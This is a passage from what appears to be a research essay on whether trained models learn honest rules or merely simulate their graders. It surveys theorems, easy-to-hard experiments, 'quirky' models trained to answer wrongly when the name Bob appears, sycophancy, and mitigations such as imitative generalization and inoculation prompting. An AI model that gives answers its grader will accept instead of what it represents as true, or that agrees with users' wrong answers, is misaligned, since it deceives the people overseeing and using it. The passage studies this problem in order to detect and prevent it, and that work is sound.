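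Theorem 5.1 covers graders who make learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is *learnable* if, given what the model observes, the grader's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the engineer mislabels a random 10% of programs. For any particular program, the right label is still the most likely verdict, so these mistakes aren't learnable. But if the engineer always approves programs with one particular kind of fault, the most likely verdict on those programs is "correct" even though they are incorrect. By the theorem, every robustly capable model is then an evaluation simulator, because it always gives the answer with the highest expected reward, which for those programs is "correct".

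The theorem applies however rare the learnable mistakes are. A model that prefers simple rules might keep answering honestly despite three such mistakes, as in the earlier calculation, but it would earn slightly less than the maximum reward and so wouldn't count as robustly capable. Real models also fall short of that standard, so a few mistakes don't guarantee that they will learn to simulate the grader.

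Theorem 5.2 covers a grader who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method is *indifferent* between robustly capable models, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. The proof has four steps:

1. Define two goals, one that rewards the most likely truth and one that rewards agreement with the grader.
2. The grader makes no mistakes in training, so the same answers are best for both goals there.
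3. Take a model that pursues agreement with the grader perfectly in every situation. It also gets the highest possible reward in training, so an indifferent training method may produce it.
4. In some situation outside training the grader is wrong, and there this model agrees with the grader instead of giving the answer it considers most likely.

The reasoning is the same as for *f* and *g*, with "agree with the grader" in place of *g*. The theorem also shows that greater capability doesn't help. The model in step 3 represents the world accurately, including the grader's weaknesses, and uses that representation to pursue the wrong goal.

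### What a simplicity preference would change

Friedl and colleagues state their result more broadly in the abstract than in Theorem 5.2. The abstract covers any training method that uses feedback and depends only on the model's behaviour. The theorem also requires indifference, and the result depends mostly on that assumption. If training is equally open to every model with a perfect score, and one of those models is an evaluation simulator, it follows almost immediately that training may produce the simulator.

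Real training isn't neutral in that way, because it reaches some rules more easily than others. A preference for simplicity makes one rule more likely than the other, but we can't tell from the theorem which one. If *c* is shorter than P, the preference favours honesty, and the result could be much better than we would expect from the theorem. If P is shorter, training could produce the simulator nearly every time, which is worse than the theorem's conclusion that this outcome is possible.

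For the theorem, Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model's picture of the world has the same variables as the world itself, which rules out ontology mismatch. They further assume that the developers and the model share a language in which every question clearly refers to one variable. Translation is then almost trivial, because *c* only has to find that variable.

With free translation, the honest rule and the simulator are both very short, and a difference of a few bits could determine which one a simplicity preference favours. The grader is also a variable in the diagram, and a robustly capable model already represents how it behaves, so the simulator can look up E as easily as the honest model can look up Y. If the simulator had to build its own model of the grader, the preference would strongly favour honesty. In the invented example, the direct translator would then save nearly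 all of the 50,000 bits.

Relaxing the assumption makes the translator longer but leaves the simulator's lookup unchanged. The theorem therefore omits the main reason Christiano and colleagues gave for expecting simplicity to favour the simulator. Friedl and colleagues point out that if the mismatch is large enough, it may be unclear what an honest answer is, since the question may refer to something with no counterpart in the model's picture of the world.

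Their definition counts a training method as indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. So a method that does favour the honest model, the direct translator, would not escape the theorem unless the developers knew that it did. To know that, they would need to know at least roughly how hard their model's concepts are to translate.

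## What easy-to-hard experiments can and cannot show

It is hard to measure how long the map from a real model's concepts to ours would be. A much easier experiment is to train the model on easy questions, grade its answers to hard ones, and try to infer from the grades which rule it learned.

A model may answer a hard question wrongly for at least two reasons. It may have learned the intended rule but be unable to apply it to that question, just as a student who understands long division can still make a mistake in a long calculation. Or it may be able to answer correctly but follow a grue-like rule instead. A right answer is evidence against only those grue-like rules that give a different answer to that question.

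Suppose two models each score 70 on a test of 100 hard questions with four options. The first follows the intended rule, works out 60 answers, and guesses the other 40, getting 10 of them right. The second could answer all 100 correctly, but it gives whatever answers its grader would accept, and the grader is right on 70 questions. Only the pattern of mistakes could distinguish the two models.

Benchmarks make this harder because people wrote the answer keys. On nearly every scored question, the correct answer is also one that some expert accepted. A model that gives answers a good expert would accept therefore gets almost full marks, however many hard questions the benchmark contains.

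### The first results

The early results were encouraging. Hase and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after it had seen easy examples, hard examples or no examples, and calculated

(easy − none) / (hard − none).

If accuracy is 50% at baseline, 58% with easy examples and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples produce 8 of the 10 points of improvement that the hard ones do, or 80%. In the main experiments, on four collections of questions, this share was between 70% and 100%. It was lower when the gap in difficulty was large. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

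Ten examples in the prompt were often enough, and ten are far too few to teach college physics. Hase and colleagues concluded that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, perhaps by encouraging it to answer from an internal representation of truth that doesn't depend on difficulty. Answering that way would be following the intended rule. But a result of 100% means only that easy examples work as well as hard ones, and correct answers to the hard examples would also fit a rule about what experts accept. The team also couldn't check whether the models had already seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

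In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied how models produce solutions separately from how they judge them. They used competition mathematics problems with official difficulty levels from 1 to 5, and gave the models solutions only for levels 1 to 3. A model with 34 billion weights then solved 32.2% of a test set covering all five levels, compared with 35.4% for a model trained on every level.

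They also trained a *reward model*, which scores solutions, on the easy problems alone. When it helped to choose among 1,024 attempts at each problem, accuracy rose to 52.5%. Without it, easy-trained models of the same size that took a majority vote among 256 attempts reached at most 46.0%. This is fairly good evidence that the reward model's rule did not go badly wrong on hard problems. If it had, searching through so many attempts would have tended to find wrong solutions that scored well.

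### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues got much less encouraging results. They ranked the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, based on how thousands of language models answered them, and divided each benchmark into tenths. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each tenth, tested each copy on the other nine, and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning. They did this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion weights from two developers.

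The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew, and at large gaps the fine-tuned model sometimes did worse than the original. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions, but performance fell quickly as the questions got harder and was poor from the sixth tenth onwards. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest tenth got worse at the easiest questions.

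The pattern varied between benchmarks. The models gained almost nothing on grade-school science questions at any distance. On arithmetic word problems, the Qwen models made moderate gains, but the Llama models made hardly any.

We learn more when fine-tuning on easy questions makes a model worse at hard ones than when it fails to help. A model that doesn't improve may lack the ability to answer hard questions. But if it answered some of them correctly before fine-tuning and gets them wrong afterwards, it had the ability, and training on correct answers to easy questions changed how it uses that ability.

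However, the change need not be a grue-like rule. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on the solutions printed in a mathematics dataset, every model got worse than it was before. The team had to replace those solutions with correct ones written by language models. So even correct training examples can make a model worse if their style leads it to reason less well.

Some of the training sets were also small. A tenth of the science benchmark is 117 questions, and a tenth of the smallest benchmark is about 76. The team left two other benchmarks out of their main results because models learned little from fewer than 55 questions. Too little training data might explain the flat result in science, but not the decline on MMLU-Pro, where each tenth has about 1,200 questions.

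Kordi and colleagues think earlier work overestimated easy-to-hard generalization, partly because it used human measures of difficulty and only two or three levels. The studies' starting models may also matter. Hase and colleagues mostly used a model that had only been pretrained, and such a model gains a lot from being shown that it should answer correctly. Kordi and colleagues started from models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, so easy examples had less existing ability left to bring out.

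### Difficulty for whom?

The two teams also measured difficulty differently. For their mathematics benchmark, Kordi and colleagues used only level 5 problems, which Sun and colleagues counted as hard. Even the easiest tenth of Kordi and colleagues' mathematics problems would therefore have been hard by Sun and colleagues' measure. The threshold τ depends on the measure of difficulty, so one experiment can miss a grue-like rule that another would expose.

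The measures can diverge widely on a single question. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It is in the hardest tenth for language models, and two models with about 70 billion weights got it wrong. A postgraduate question about depositing thin films with pulses of plasma is in the easiest tenth.

Many of the questions Kordi and colleagues classed as hard are easy for people to label, so a model's failure on them is weak evidence that it has learned to exploit the limits of human judgement. Measures of difficulty for people, such as school grade, are more relevant here, but the questions Hase and colleagues tested were well below the difficulty at which expert labellers fail.

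A rule that switches at τ also needs some way to detect difficulty. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal of difficulty in models' internal activity just before the models began to answer. They used competition problems whose difficulty for secondary school students was known. A linear probe predicted difficulty for the students with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. When one model reasoned for longer, the correlation for its success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40, while the correlation for human difficulty hardly changed.

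*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Its best correlation was 0.88 for difficulty measured on people and 0.58 for word problems that language models rated for difficulty.

This is somewhat worrying, because if a pretrained model already has a clear signal for "hard for people", a rule that switches on that signal needs few extra bits, and fewer than a rule that switches where problems become hard for the model itself. The signal may be cruder than it sounds, since a classifier given only which words a problem contained reached 0.72 to 0.74. Students' difficulty in solving a problem also differs from labellers' difficulty in judging an answer. A probe can find a signal that the model never uses, though Lugoloobi and colleagues did find that models write longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, even when the models reliably solve them.

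### The same procedure in another format

Hard questions often differ from easy ones in form as well as difficulty. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, tested changes in form and difficulty separately. Each of their problems lists the steps of a task, how long each step takes and which steps must come before others. The model has to find the shortest time in which the task can be finished if independent steps can run at the same time. The answer is the total time taken by the slowest chain of dependent steps.

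Each problem came in three formats: ordinary English, a graph written as a list of steps and their successors, and a Python program with its input. The same procedure solves all three. The researchers trained small Qwen models on one format at a time by four methods:

- fine-tuning on bare answers;
- fine-tuning on worked solutions from a larger model;
- fine-tuning repeatedly on the model's own correct solutions;
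- reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers.

One study of easy-to-hard generalization measured a problem's complexity by adding up the steps and links in its graph, and trained models on 802 problems with a complexity of at most 14. Every method except fine-tuning on answers alone improved the models on more complex problems in the same format, and reinforcement learning improved them most. Writing out the reasoning may have made the difference, much as a written tally helped small transformers generalize parity to longer strings.

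When the format changed instead, performance barely improved, and some models got worse. A few combinations of model and method transferred to another format by a statistically significant amount, but even these did much worse there than in the format they had trained on.

In one example, a model trained on graphs got a problem in English about buying headphones wrong. The buyer finds out what is available (15 minutes), then reads reviews (15) and watches a video (10) in parallel, then adds a pair to the cart (1) and enters card details (3). The longest chain of steps takes 15 + 15 + 1 + 3 = 34 minutes, but the model added up all five times and answered 44. Its rule gives the right answer whenever no steps can overlap, so a training set of simple sequences would not have revealed the mistake.

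"Find the longest chain in graphs, and add everything up in English" seems about right as a description of the model's behaviour, but it may not be the rule the model learned. It looks like a rule with an arbitrary switch to a person who can see that the graph and English problems are the same. A small model may have no representation in which they are the same. In that case, applying one procedure to both formats would require translating between them, which the model was never trained to do.

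A further experiment suggests that the model had learned something more general than its performance had shown. The smallest model solved 53.8% of English problems after 40 steps of reinforcement learning on English. It solved 78.2% when 40 steps on graphs came before the English training, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps on English alone. The graph training shouldn't have helped so much if it had taught only a rule about graphs.

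Starting with graphs also helped with the code format, where accuracy reached 78.7%, against 37.3% for the same amount of training on code alone. But on the English planning problems, starting with code instead of graphs left accuracy at 38.2%, lower than with no preparation in another format. Even when graphs came first, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 57.3% when the same English problems were written in African American Vernacular English. So failure in a new format doesn't show that a model lacks the procedure, and success on harder problems in one format gives little reason to expect success on hard questions that also look different.

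### Models with a known wrong rule

In these experiments, the researchers had to infer a model's rule from its answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training the wrong rule into the models. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contains the name Bob. When the name is Bob, the models are trained to treat a city as the capital of its region if it is the largest city there, and a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high.

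This is a grue-like rule with a name in place of a date. The researchers know exactly what the rule is, and they can check that a model can answer correctly by asking it questions as Alice. They made 96 such models, one for each pairing of eight pretrained models with twelve sets of questions.

They then tested whether a linear probe could read the truth from a model's activity while the model answered as Bob. They measured this with the *AUROC*, the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. Probes trained in Alice's contexts mostly still tracked the truth in Bob's. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance.

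In a more demanding test, probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions were used on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The untruthful baseline had an AUROC of 0.53 and the truthful one 0.87. The best kind of probe averaged 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between them. The share recovered ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on judging whether reviews were positive, excluding two subjects where the gap was too small to give a reliable figure.

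The probes also have a grue problem. In Alice's contexts, the model's output matches the correct answer, so a probe trained there could learn to predict either. When the name changed to Bob, probes on the middle layers mostly predicted the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead. The labels and the type of probe were the same, so the difference came from the activity in the layers.

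Which rules are easiest for a probe to read therefore depends on the layer, so each layer is a different reference language. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on its training distribution as it does at the best layer. That worked well in their experiments, but they knew the correct answers in Bob's contexts and could see that earlier layers generalized better. Someone probing a model on questions that nobody can answer would have to assume that earlier layers generalize better there too.

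*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) trains a probe with almost no labels by finding a direction in the model's activity along which a statement and its negation get opposite, confident scores. These probes rarely switched to reporting the model's output, but they were less accurate. Training them on all the questions, including Bob's, reduced the recovered gap from 54% to 15%, even though using unlabelled hard questions was supposed to be their advantage.

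Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment with two models of about 3 billion weights, one of them a recurrent network. Most probes trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones had an average AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.78, but on two arithmetic tasks they were close to chance. The recurrent model's own scores on Alice's hard questions reveal a difference between these two failures that the probe results alone would not. On modular arithmetic, the model scored only 0.59, so the probes had little knowledge to find. On squaring, it scored 0.77, so it had some ability that the probes missed.

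The quirky models are easier cases than the ones that matter most. They were fine-tuned on correct answers to Alice's hard questions as well as her easy ones, which may have made the truth easier to read from their activity. Nobody could supply such answers for questions beyond human judgement. A name in the prompt is also a much clearer boundary than the point where a grader starts to make mistakes.

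### When something is easier to read than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that standard tests overstate how well these methods work because nothing in the questions stands out more than the truth. For each of many arithmetic word problems, they paired a correct solution with an incorrect one and made one of the two, chosen at random, stand out. In one version, a character in the prompt agreed with the chosen solution.

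The character's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The methods included a probe trained only on labelled comparisons of two numbers. Those easy examples involved no characters, so the probe could not learn from their labels to ignore a character's opinion.

In another test, the statements came from a fact-checking website, and each had a truth label and a political leaning. The prompts asked whether the statements were true. Every method that worked without labels for these statements, except ensembles of one kind of probe, gave answers that matched political leaning better than truth. The researchers also tried methods that combined easy labelled examples with hard unlabelled ones, but no method they tried was reliable on all their tests.

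An experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) also shows this dependence on the model. The researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Their method, which searches for labels that the model can predict from one another, did no better than guessing. The rule is very short in English, but nothing about judging poems makes it salient to a pretrained model.

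Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, and fine-tuning might do better. Still, their experiment shows that a preference for a character's agreement can survive training on easy, correctly labelled examples, and such agreement is quite close to a grader's approval.

### A test that would separate the explanations

To find out whether a model learned the intended rule or the grader's, an experiment needs hard questions to which the researchers know the correct answers. A plausible grader must get these questions wrong in a predictable way, so that the researchers know which wrong answer to look for. There must also be separate evidence that the model can answer them correctly. The training set should contain only easier questions that the grader gets right.

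Suppose there are 200 such questions with four options each. A model that follows either rule succeeds in applying it 90% of the time and otherwise guesses, while a model without the ability guesses every time. The expected results are:

| Model | Correct answer | Grader's wrong answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the intended rule | 185 | 5 | 10 |
| Tracks the grader | 5 | 185 | 10 |
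| Lacks the ability | 50 | 50 | 100 |

On a question the grader gets wrong, a correct answer is 37 times as likely under the intended rule as under the grader-tracking rule. Four such answers therefore favour the intended rule by about 1.9 million to one, enough to outweigh a 20-bit preference (about a million to one) for the grader-tracking rule. On an ordinary hard question, which the grader gets right, a correct answer is equally likely under both rules, so adding thousands of these questions to the test would not change the odds.

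Real models that lack an ability don't guess evenly. They were trained on text by people who make the same mistakes as the grader, so they may give the grader's wrong answer without tracking the grader. The test therefore needs separate evidence that the model has the ability. A probe's confidence isn't such evidence, because Canavan and colleagues found that their methods gave about as much confidence on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on arithmetic.

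Finding another method that gets more out of the same model is better evidence that a probe has missed information. In one experiment, a probe trained on easy examples separated safe from malicious computer commands with an AUROC of 0.67. Another probe on the same model, trained on a balanced mixture of the commands, reached 0.75. The model's activity therefore contained information that the first probe had missed.

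Code review would be a good subject for the test. Researchers could train a model to judge programs that human reviewers assess accurately, then test it on programs with a type of fault that reviewers routinely overlook. In a separate session, they could ask the model for an input that makes each program fail, and run the program to check. If the model can produce such inputs but still calls the programs correct when asked to review them, inability is no longer a good explanation for its wrong reviews. The researchers should also test the model on the same review questions before fine-tuning, since it may already overlook these faults.

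Each existing experiment has part of this design. Mallen and colleagues had known answers, predictable mistakes and evidence of ability, but they trained the mistakes in directly, so their results don't show which rule models would have learned from easy questions alone. Canavan and colleagues used easy training data and a misleading opinion, but they didn't include such an opinion with the easy examples. Bowkis and colleagues propose training on feedback from non-experts and having experts mark the results. This comes closest to the full design, provided the experts choose questions on which the non-experts make the same mistake.

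Passing the test would rule out a model that simulates the test's particular grader. A model that simulates the experts who wrote the answer key would also pass, and it would be wrong only on questions where those experts are wrong. Researchers could look for this more general kind of evaluation simulator by changing who the model thinks will grade it. They could give the model the same programs twice, describing first a grader who overlooks faults in handling dates and then one who overlooks faults in handling memory. A model that reports what it represents as true should give both graders the same verdicts, while one that adapts to its grader should approve programs with date faults for the first and programs with memory faults for the second.

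## Ways to make the intended rule the simplest one

A good test can catch a grue-like rule after training, but it would be better if training didn't produce one. Trainers can favour the intended rule by changing the learner's reference language, or by changing the data so that a grue-like rule no longer fits equally well. They can change the language with complexity and time penalties, with the penalty that kept bad advice confined to medicine, or through the choice of input encoding. More ambitious proposals replace the network's inductive bias with people's preferences among rules, or label each training example with information about the grader or the behaviour it shows.

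### People's judgement in place of the network's

Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) starts with a set D of questions with known answers and a set D* of important questions whose answers aren't yet known. D might contain forecasting questions from past years, and D* questions about coming years. The usual approach is to fit a network to D and run it on D*. Its answers then depend on which network has the smallest weights, or which one training reaches most easily. Christiano thinks these preferences match very poorly with what a sensible person would believe after studying D.

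He proposes that people take the step from D to D* instead. If D is small, someone can read all of it and answer a random sample of the questions in D*. A network then learns from those answers how that person would answer the rest of D*. It only has to generalize from a random sample to other questions of the same kind, which networks do well.

If D has billions of examples, nobody can read it. Training then searches for a text Z of background assumptions that maximises

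log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over all the examples (x, y) in D. Prior(Z) is how probable people find Z on its face, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability they would give to the answer *y* if they took Z for granted. People only ever judge one example at a time. Networks learn to imitate their judgements, so the search doesn't have to consult a person at every step. Once it has found the best text, people use that text to answer a sample of D*, and a network imitates them on the rest. This is the method that later work calls *imitative generalization*.

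In a common example, the data are photographs of dogs. Every husky in D is standing on snow, but some of those in D* are on grass. Two rules fit D equally well: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "if the lower half of the picture is white, it shows a husky". The second may well be easier for a network. Suppose people consider the first a million times as plausible. The sum over D is the same for both, so the first scores about 20 bits higher, however many huskies on snow D contains.

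Christiano compares the people in this scheme to the programming language of a universal prior, and Z to the program. The method gives the learner the language of people who already project green, but it doesn't prove that green is a better predicate than grue.

In a companion essay, Christiano argues that a poor prior is dangerous as well as inefficient. A network with a poor prior may predict best by learning an internal reasoner that has a better prior, and that reasoner's preferences would then determine the answers to hard questions. A learner that starts with the best available prior would gain less from learning such a reasoner.

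The search can accept a strange hypothesis if it predicts well. Suppose people consider a hypothesis 2^40 times less plausible than its rival, but it gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9, while the rival gives 0.8. Each example then adds log₂(0.9/0.8), or about 0.17 bits, in its favour, so about 240 examples make up for its lower initial plausibility. But if the hypothesis is stated in terms people can't follow, they can't work out which answers it implies, so the examples add nothing in its favour even if it is true. The best hypothesis about a large network's data could easily be one that people can't follow.

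Christiano's answer is to let Z be a library that nobody reads in full. A second network would produce any part of it on request, and AI assistants would debate what follows from it, citing short passages that a person can check. In later comments he was less optimistic. He expected Z to be about as large as the network's weights and to look much like them, and he wondered whether the method in some sense restated the original problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* also treats how to represent such background hypotheses as the central issue.

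In another version, Z is a neural network with written notes on what its parts detect. A person who trusts the notes can use the network without understanding every calculation. However, a note that calls the snow detector a "husky detector" would fit the photographs in D perfectly. Someone has to notice that ears, tail and coat have no effect on the detector and reject the note as implausible.

The method still uses a human simulator, because its final answers come from an imitation of people. It tries to give the simulated people everything the network has learned, through Z. If Z leaves out how a thief could fool the vault's camera, the answer about the diamond will still be wrong.

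The method also doesn't rule out rare failures. A reader pointed out that a model trained on N answers and then used on 10N more could give a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. It would get through training without failing about 90% of the time, and then fail at least once in use about 63% of the time. Christiano agreed that training on a random sample guarantees only good average quality, and he left this problem to other methods.

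### Making honesty pay for itself

In Christiano's illustration of why the honest rule might not be the simplest, a world model of N bits needs 10,000 more bits to answer honestly but only 1,000 more to predict a person's answer. The honest model uses extra bits to specify rules of language that its description of people already contains. In 2021 Christiano proposed specifying language first and then using it to shorten the description of people.

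The model has two outputs, one that answers honestly and one that predicts what a person would say. Imagine choosing its parameters in two stages:

1. Choose both outputs and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions.
2. Choose the other half at random, and keep choosing again until the two outputs agree on every question in a carefully labelled training set.

The agreement test saves bits because it rules out most ways of completing the model. If only one completion in 1,024 passes, it takes ten fewer bits to specify one that does. Christiano supposes that a random description of people has a 2^(−10,000) chance of using language correctly, which is also the chance of hitting on the honest output at random. The test then saves 10,000 bits:

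| | Predicts people only | Honest only | Both outputs, with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | N | N | N |
| Outputs | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Saved by the test | 0 | 0 | −10,000 |
| Total | N + 1,000 | N + 10,000 | N + 1,000 |

This removes honesty's disadvantage but only produces a tie. To break the tie, Christiano adds some questions that ordinary labellers get wrong but a more careful process, perhaps with AI assistance, gets right. A model must then predict the careful process instead of the ordinary labellers to fit the answers, which he assumes takes 2,000 bits instead of 1,000. This gives honesty a 1,000-bit advantage. He describes the assumptions behind this calculation as somewhat heroic.

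In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Evan Hubinger looks for models that could exploit the new prior. He mainly finds that the agreement test is too lenient. A model can get the saving from any condition it can impose on its own second half, and the only bits it has to add are those that state the condition. For instance, it could require its world model to be logically consistent. An honest model can impose that condition too, but if consistency and agreement about language partly overlap as conditions, agreement no longer saves the full 10,000 bits.

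The most damaging condition is that the world model must predict one part of each training input from another part. This condition is short to state, and it may determine almost the whole world model, including how people talk. If it already determines 9,500 of the 10,000 bits about language, agreement saves only the other 500, and the honest model is again 9,500 bits longer than its rival. Hubinger considers this problem essentially fatal to the original proposal.

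His repair is to test agreement on all possible inputs instead of only those in the training set, so that the test reveals nothing about the training data. But some of those inputs would hopelessly confuse a person, and an honest answer shouldn't have to match a confused one. The test must therefore apply only to questions that the person in the model should understand. Hubinger calls the resulting problem "rocks for brains". The second stage can describe a person who understands nothing, so the test never applies and saves nothing. Hubinger considers this basically fatal to the repaired version.

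A person in the model could also behave so that some complicated event never happens. For example, if nobody ever chooses to live for a million years, the model doesn't have to specify what such a person would say. Hubinger found a change to the procedure that doubles the complexity of this trick, but that may not be enough.

He is fairly hopeful about some of the remaining problems. One could deal with "rocks for brains" by applying the test to a fixed set of basic facts, if one can define that set without referring to a model of a person. But both fatal problems arise because the trainers meant the test to reward correct language, and a learner can satisfy it in other ways that take fewer bits. Changing the prior doesn't remove the choice between intended and unintended rules, because the new prior can favour different unintended ones.

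### Telling the model how good its grader is

Trainers who can't improve the grader may still be able to describe it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a label to each training prompt that describes how the answer will be judged. When people use the model, the label describes a better judge than any in training. Harris and colleagues hope the model will connect the grader's faults with the label and drop them when the label changes. They argue that describing one's feedback accurately is easier than giving perfect feedback.

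Their first experiment was about political bias. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on responses written from four standpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The responses were weaker when the request came from the opposing side. Each training prompt named the standpoint. The test prompts used the label "unbiased", which had never appeared in training, and the model had to argue both sides of an issue. Another language model judged whether it had treated the two sides equally well.

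It did so in 64.8% of 1,350 pairs, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. The result with shuffled labels shows that extra text in the prompt wasn't enough to produce the gain. But before any fine-tuning, the model scored 82.0% with the same "unbiased" instruction, although it also refused more often. The labels therefore reversed a little under half of the drop caused by the biased training. The judge was closely related to the model that wrote the training responses, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures as showing only the direction of the effect.

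In the second experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition, and a Qwen model with 7 billion weights had to say whether it was correct. The trainers used reinforcement learning with a simulated grader whose suggestibility, *s*, varied between 0.5 and 1.5:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | the larger of 1 and *s* | 0 |
| User is wrong | *s* | 1 |

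The label gave *s* as a percentage, from 33% to 100%, and the test used 0%. The rate of false agreement was 21.6% with this training, 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled labels. Accuracy rose from 51.5% without labels to 73.8% with them. The averages don't show that the model learned to follow the label in six of the nine training runs and remained sycophantic in the other three.

The reward table shows why labels helped so much. On average *s* is 1, so when the user is wrong, a model that can't see *s* gets the same average reward for agreeing as for objecting. Training without labels therefore doesn't reward it for becoming more honest. A model that can see the label gets more reward for objecting whenever *s* is below 1, which is the case for every label below 67%. The 0% label was new, but it only extended a range of labels at which the model had already received more reward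 for honesty. The reward also depended on the true sum, so the trainers did use correct answers. Generalizing to a grader better than any that has ever existed would be a much larger extrapolation.

The phrase "ideal grader" can have a grue-like reading. Suppose the training labels on medical questions are "nurse", "family doctor" and "panel of specialists". A model could learn to meet the standard that the label describes, or it could use the label to infer who graded the answer and predict that grader's verdict. The two readings agree on every training example. Given the label "ideal grader", the first reading leads to the true answer, while the second leads to the verdict most likely to be recorded under that label, which is probably the specialists' verdict. The readings give different answers only where the specialists are wrong.

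The Alignment Research Center raised this objection in 2022 against a similar proposal, in which each label carried a number *n* for the strength of the overseer who produced it. A model that imitated only one strong overseer would fail, because it also has to reproduce the weaker overseers' mistakes. The simplest way to do well at every *n* is probably to model the process that produced the training data. Such a model would behave badly when given an *n* that that process could never produce, or one whose most likely explanation is an accident.

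Harris and colleagues also discuss the objection. They expect a model to take the label at face value to some extent, because the label gives it information about the grader that it couldn't otherwise have, and they see no conflict between the two readings. They remain uncertain and think the problem deserves more attention. Their argument seems reasonable for a grader who could exist, such as an unbiased editor or a strict arithmetic teacher, since both are familiar from ordinary text. It is weaker for an ideal grader, because only correctly labelled questions that the best available grader gets wrong could penalise the second reading, and the training data contains none.

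### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

*Inoculation prompting* keeps the training answers the same but adds an instruction to each prompt to show the unwanted behaviour. The trainers remove this instruction before anyone uses the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths problems, written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did both. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it still answered in Spanish but almost never used capitals.

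Tan and colleagues think the method works because the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising. As an invented example, suppose the model initially gives a Spanish answer a probability of one in a thousand. The training loss from the choice of language is about 10 bits, and changing the weights so that the model always speaks Spanish removes it. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 95%, only 0.07 bits remain, so changing the weights would reduce the loss very little. In terms of conditional description length, the weights don't need to encode the rule because the prompt already contains it.

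The instruction works only if the model associates its wording with the unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, a model was first trained to write in capitals when its prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". In a second round of training on capitalised Spanish, "You are Bob" reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as the explicit instruction did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. In another test, an instruction that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the unwanted behaviour had no effect.

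Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on a shortcut. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews that mention ambience score higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, at least with the best wording. An instruction that named a different topic, such as food, did much worse.

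Prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training generally worked better. The correlation was 0.90 for the reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other cases. But the method can be fragile. One instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right, and changing "behave" to "respond" made it much less effective. Choosing prompts by their strength also failed for a model that hadn't learned to follow instructions, and preliminary results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

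The method's effect on a rule of saying what the grader would accept is less clear. The matching instruction would be "give the answer the grader will accept". In the Spanish example, each answer shows both habits, so if an instruction explains one, the model can still learn the other. On easy questions, the accepted answer is also the true one, so the instruction explains the whole label, with nothing left for truthfulness to explain. The model might then learn neither rule from the labels and keep whatever tendency it had before.

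One of Wichers and colleagues' experiments comes close to this case. They trained a small model on maths problems in which the user had always proposed the right answer, and the training answers praised the user before working through the solution. Agreeing with the user and checking the answer therefore gave the same verdict. Without inoculation, the model learned to agree with wrong answers as well. Most inoculation instructions that stated or assumed that the user was correct reduced this, and most of them lowered accuracy only slightly. This is encouraging, but the worked solutions gave the model something to learn besides the verdict.

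### What remains after inoculation

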